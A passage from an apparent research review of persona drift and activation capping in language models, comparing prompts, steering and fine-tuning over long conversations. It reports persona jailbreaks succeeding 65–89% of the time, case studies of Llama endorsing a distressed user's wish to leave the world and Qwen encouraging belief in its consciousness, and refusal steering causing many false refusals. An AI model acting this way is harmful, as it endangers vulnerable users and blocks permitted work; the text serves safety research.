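To test whether drift is associated with harmful answers, the researchers used two-turn conversations. The first turn gave the model a role and an unrelated question, and the second asked for something harmful. Across 2,750 first turns, distance from the assistant end correlated with the rate of harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, accounting for about 15–27% of the variation. The role also mattered. Models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, though the two roles were about equally far from the assistant end.

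### Capping the drift

Lu and colleagues' remedy, activation capping, is a form of gated steering that acts only when an activation falls too low on the axis:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of the activation h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v = (1, 0) and τ = 2.

| Activation before | Position minus τ | Activation after capping | After adding 1.5v every time |
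|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 3) | −1.5 | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |
| (2.6, 3) | 0.6 | (2.6, 3) | (4.1, 3) |

Capping moves the first activation only as far as needed and leaves the second unchanged, while ordinary steering pushes both. Capping also applies a larger correction to an activation that has drifted further during the conversation.

The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-play data and capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 persona jailbreaks, this cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The jailbreaks had succeeded 65–89% of the time across the three original models, so a cut of that size would still leave more than a quarter of them working. The researchers also used these same tests to choose the layers and τ, so the result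 may look a little better than it would on new tests.

The evidence from long conversations consists of a few case studies. In one, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that the model was becoming conscious, and capping made its replies more measured. The capped runs replayed the original user's messages, so they don't show how a user would have responded to the safer answers.

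Capping also isn't quite a refusal method. Ordinary steering toward the assistant end mostly made models redirect harmful questions to harmless answers, and increased refusals only slightly. Capping should help when a harmful answer comes from a change of character, but there is less reason to expect it to help when a model gives in to a harmful request while still behaving as an assistant.

### Prompts, steering and training over the same turns

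We found no study that compares refusal under all three methods in the same long conversations. The closest comparisons measure whether models keep expressing a concept. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) compares a system prompt with several steering methods in the same 20-turn conversations on Qwen3-8B, using five concepts. The paper's own method removes the parts of a steering vector that are shared with other concepts. The table shows the share of replies that were fluent and expressed the concept.

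| Method | First reply | Last reply |
|---|---|---|
| Their steering method | 93% | 80% |
| System prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Difference-in-means steering | 36% | 10% |

With the prompt, replies stayed fluent but stopped expressing the concept. With the paper's steering method, the share of replies that expressed the concept rose from 95% to 98%, but the replies became less fluent. Steering acts on every new token, so it doesn't fade like a prompt, but its side effects can build up because earlier steered replies stay in the model's context. Difference-in-means steering, the usual way to steer a model toward refusal, ended in repetition loops.

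*DIAL* (2026) includes a fine-tuned model in such a comparison over ten turns. When the conversation specified the concept only once, the fine-tuned model stopped expressing it from the second turn, and prompting also became less effective. This is weak evidence about trained refusal, because the fine-tuned model relied on a line of text before its answer, and that line was missing in later turns. *DIAL*'s steering method also weakened, scoring 0.75 overall by turn 10, but a variant trained on longer conversations stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout. Including long conversations in safety training might similarly help refusal last.

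There is little evidence on how well refusal steering lasts through a long conversation. O'Brien and colleagues found that it helped Phi-3 Mini resist attacks spread over several turns, but it also caused many false refusals. Gated steering might weaken during a conversation. Kwon and colleagues' method, for example, steers the model only when its activations already point toward refusal, so a conversation that weakened this signal could switch the steering off. A fair comparison would place the same harmful and harmless requests after conversations of different lengths, with and without pressure, and measure both false refusals and harmful answers.
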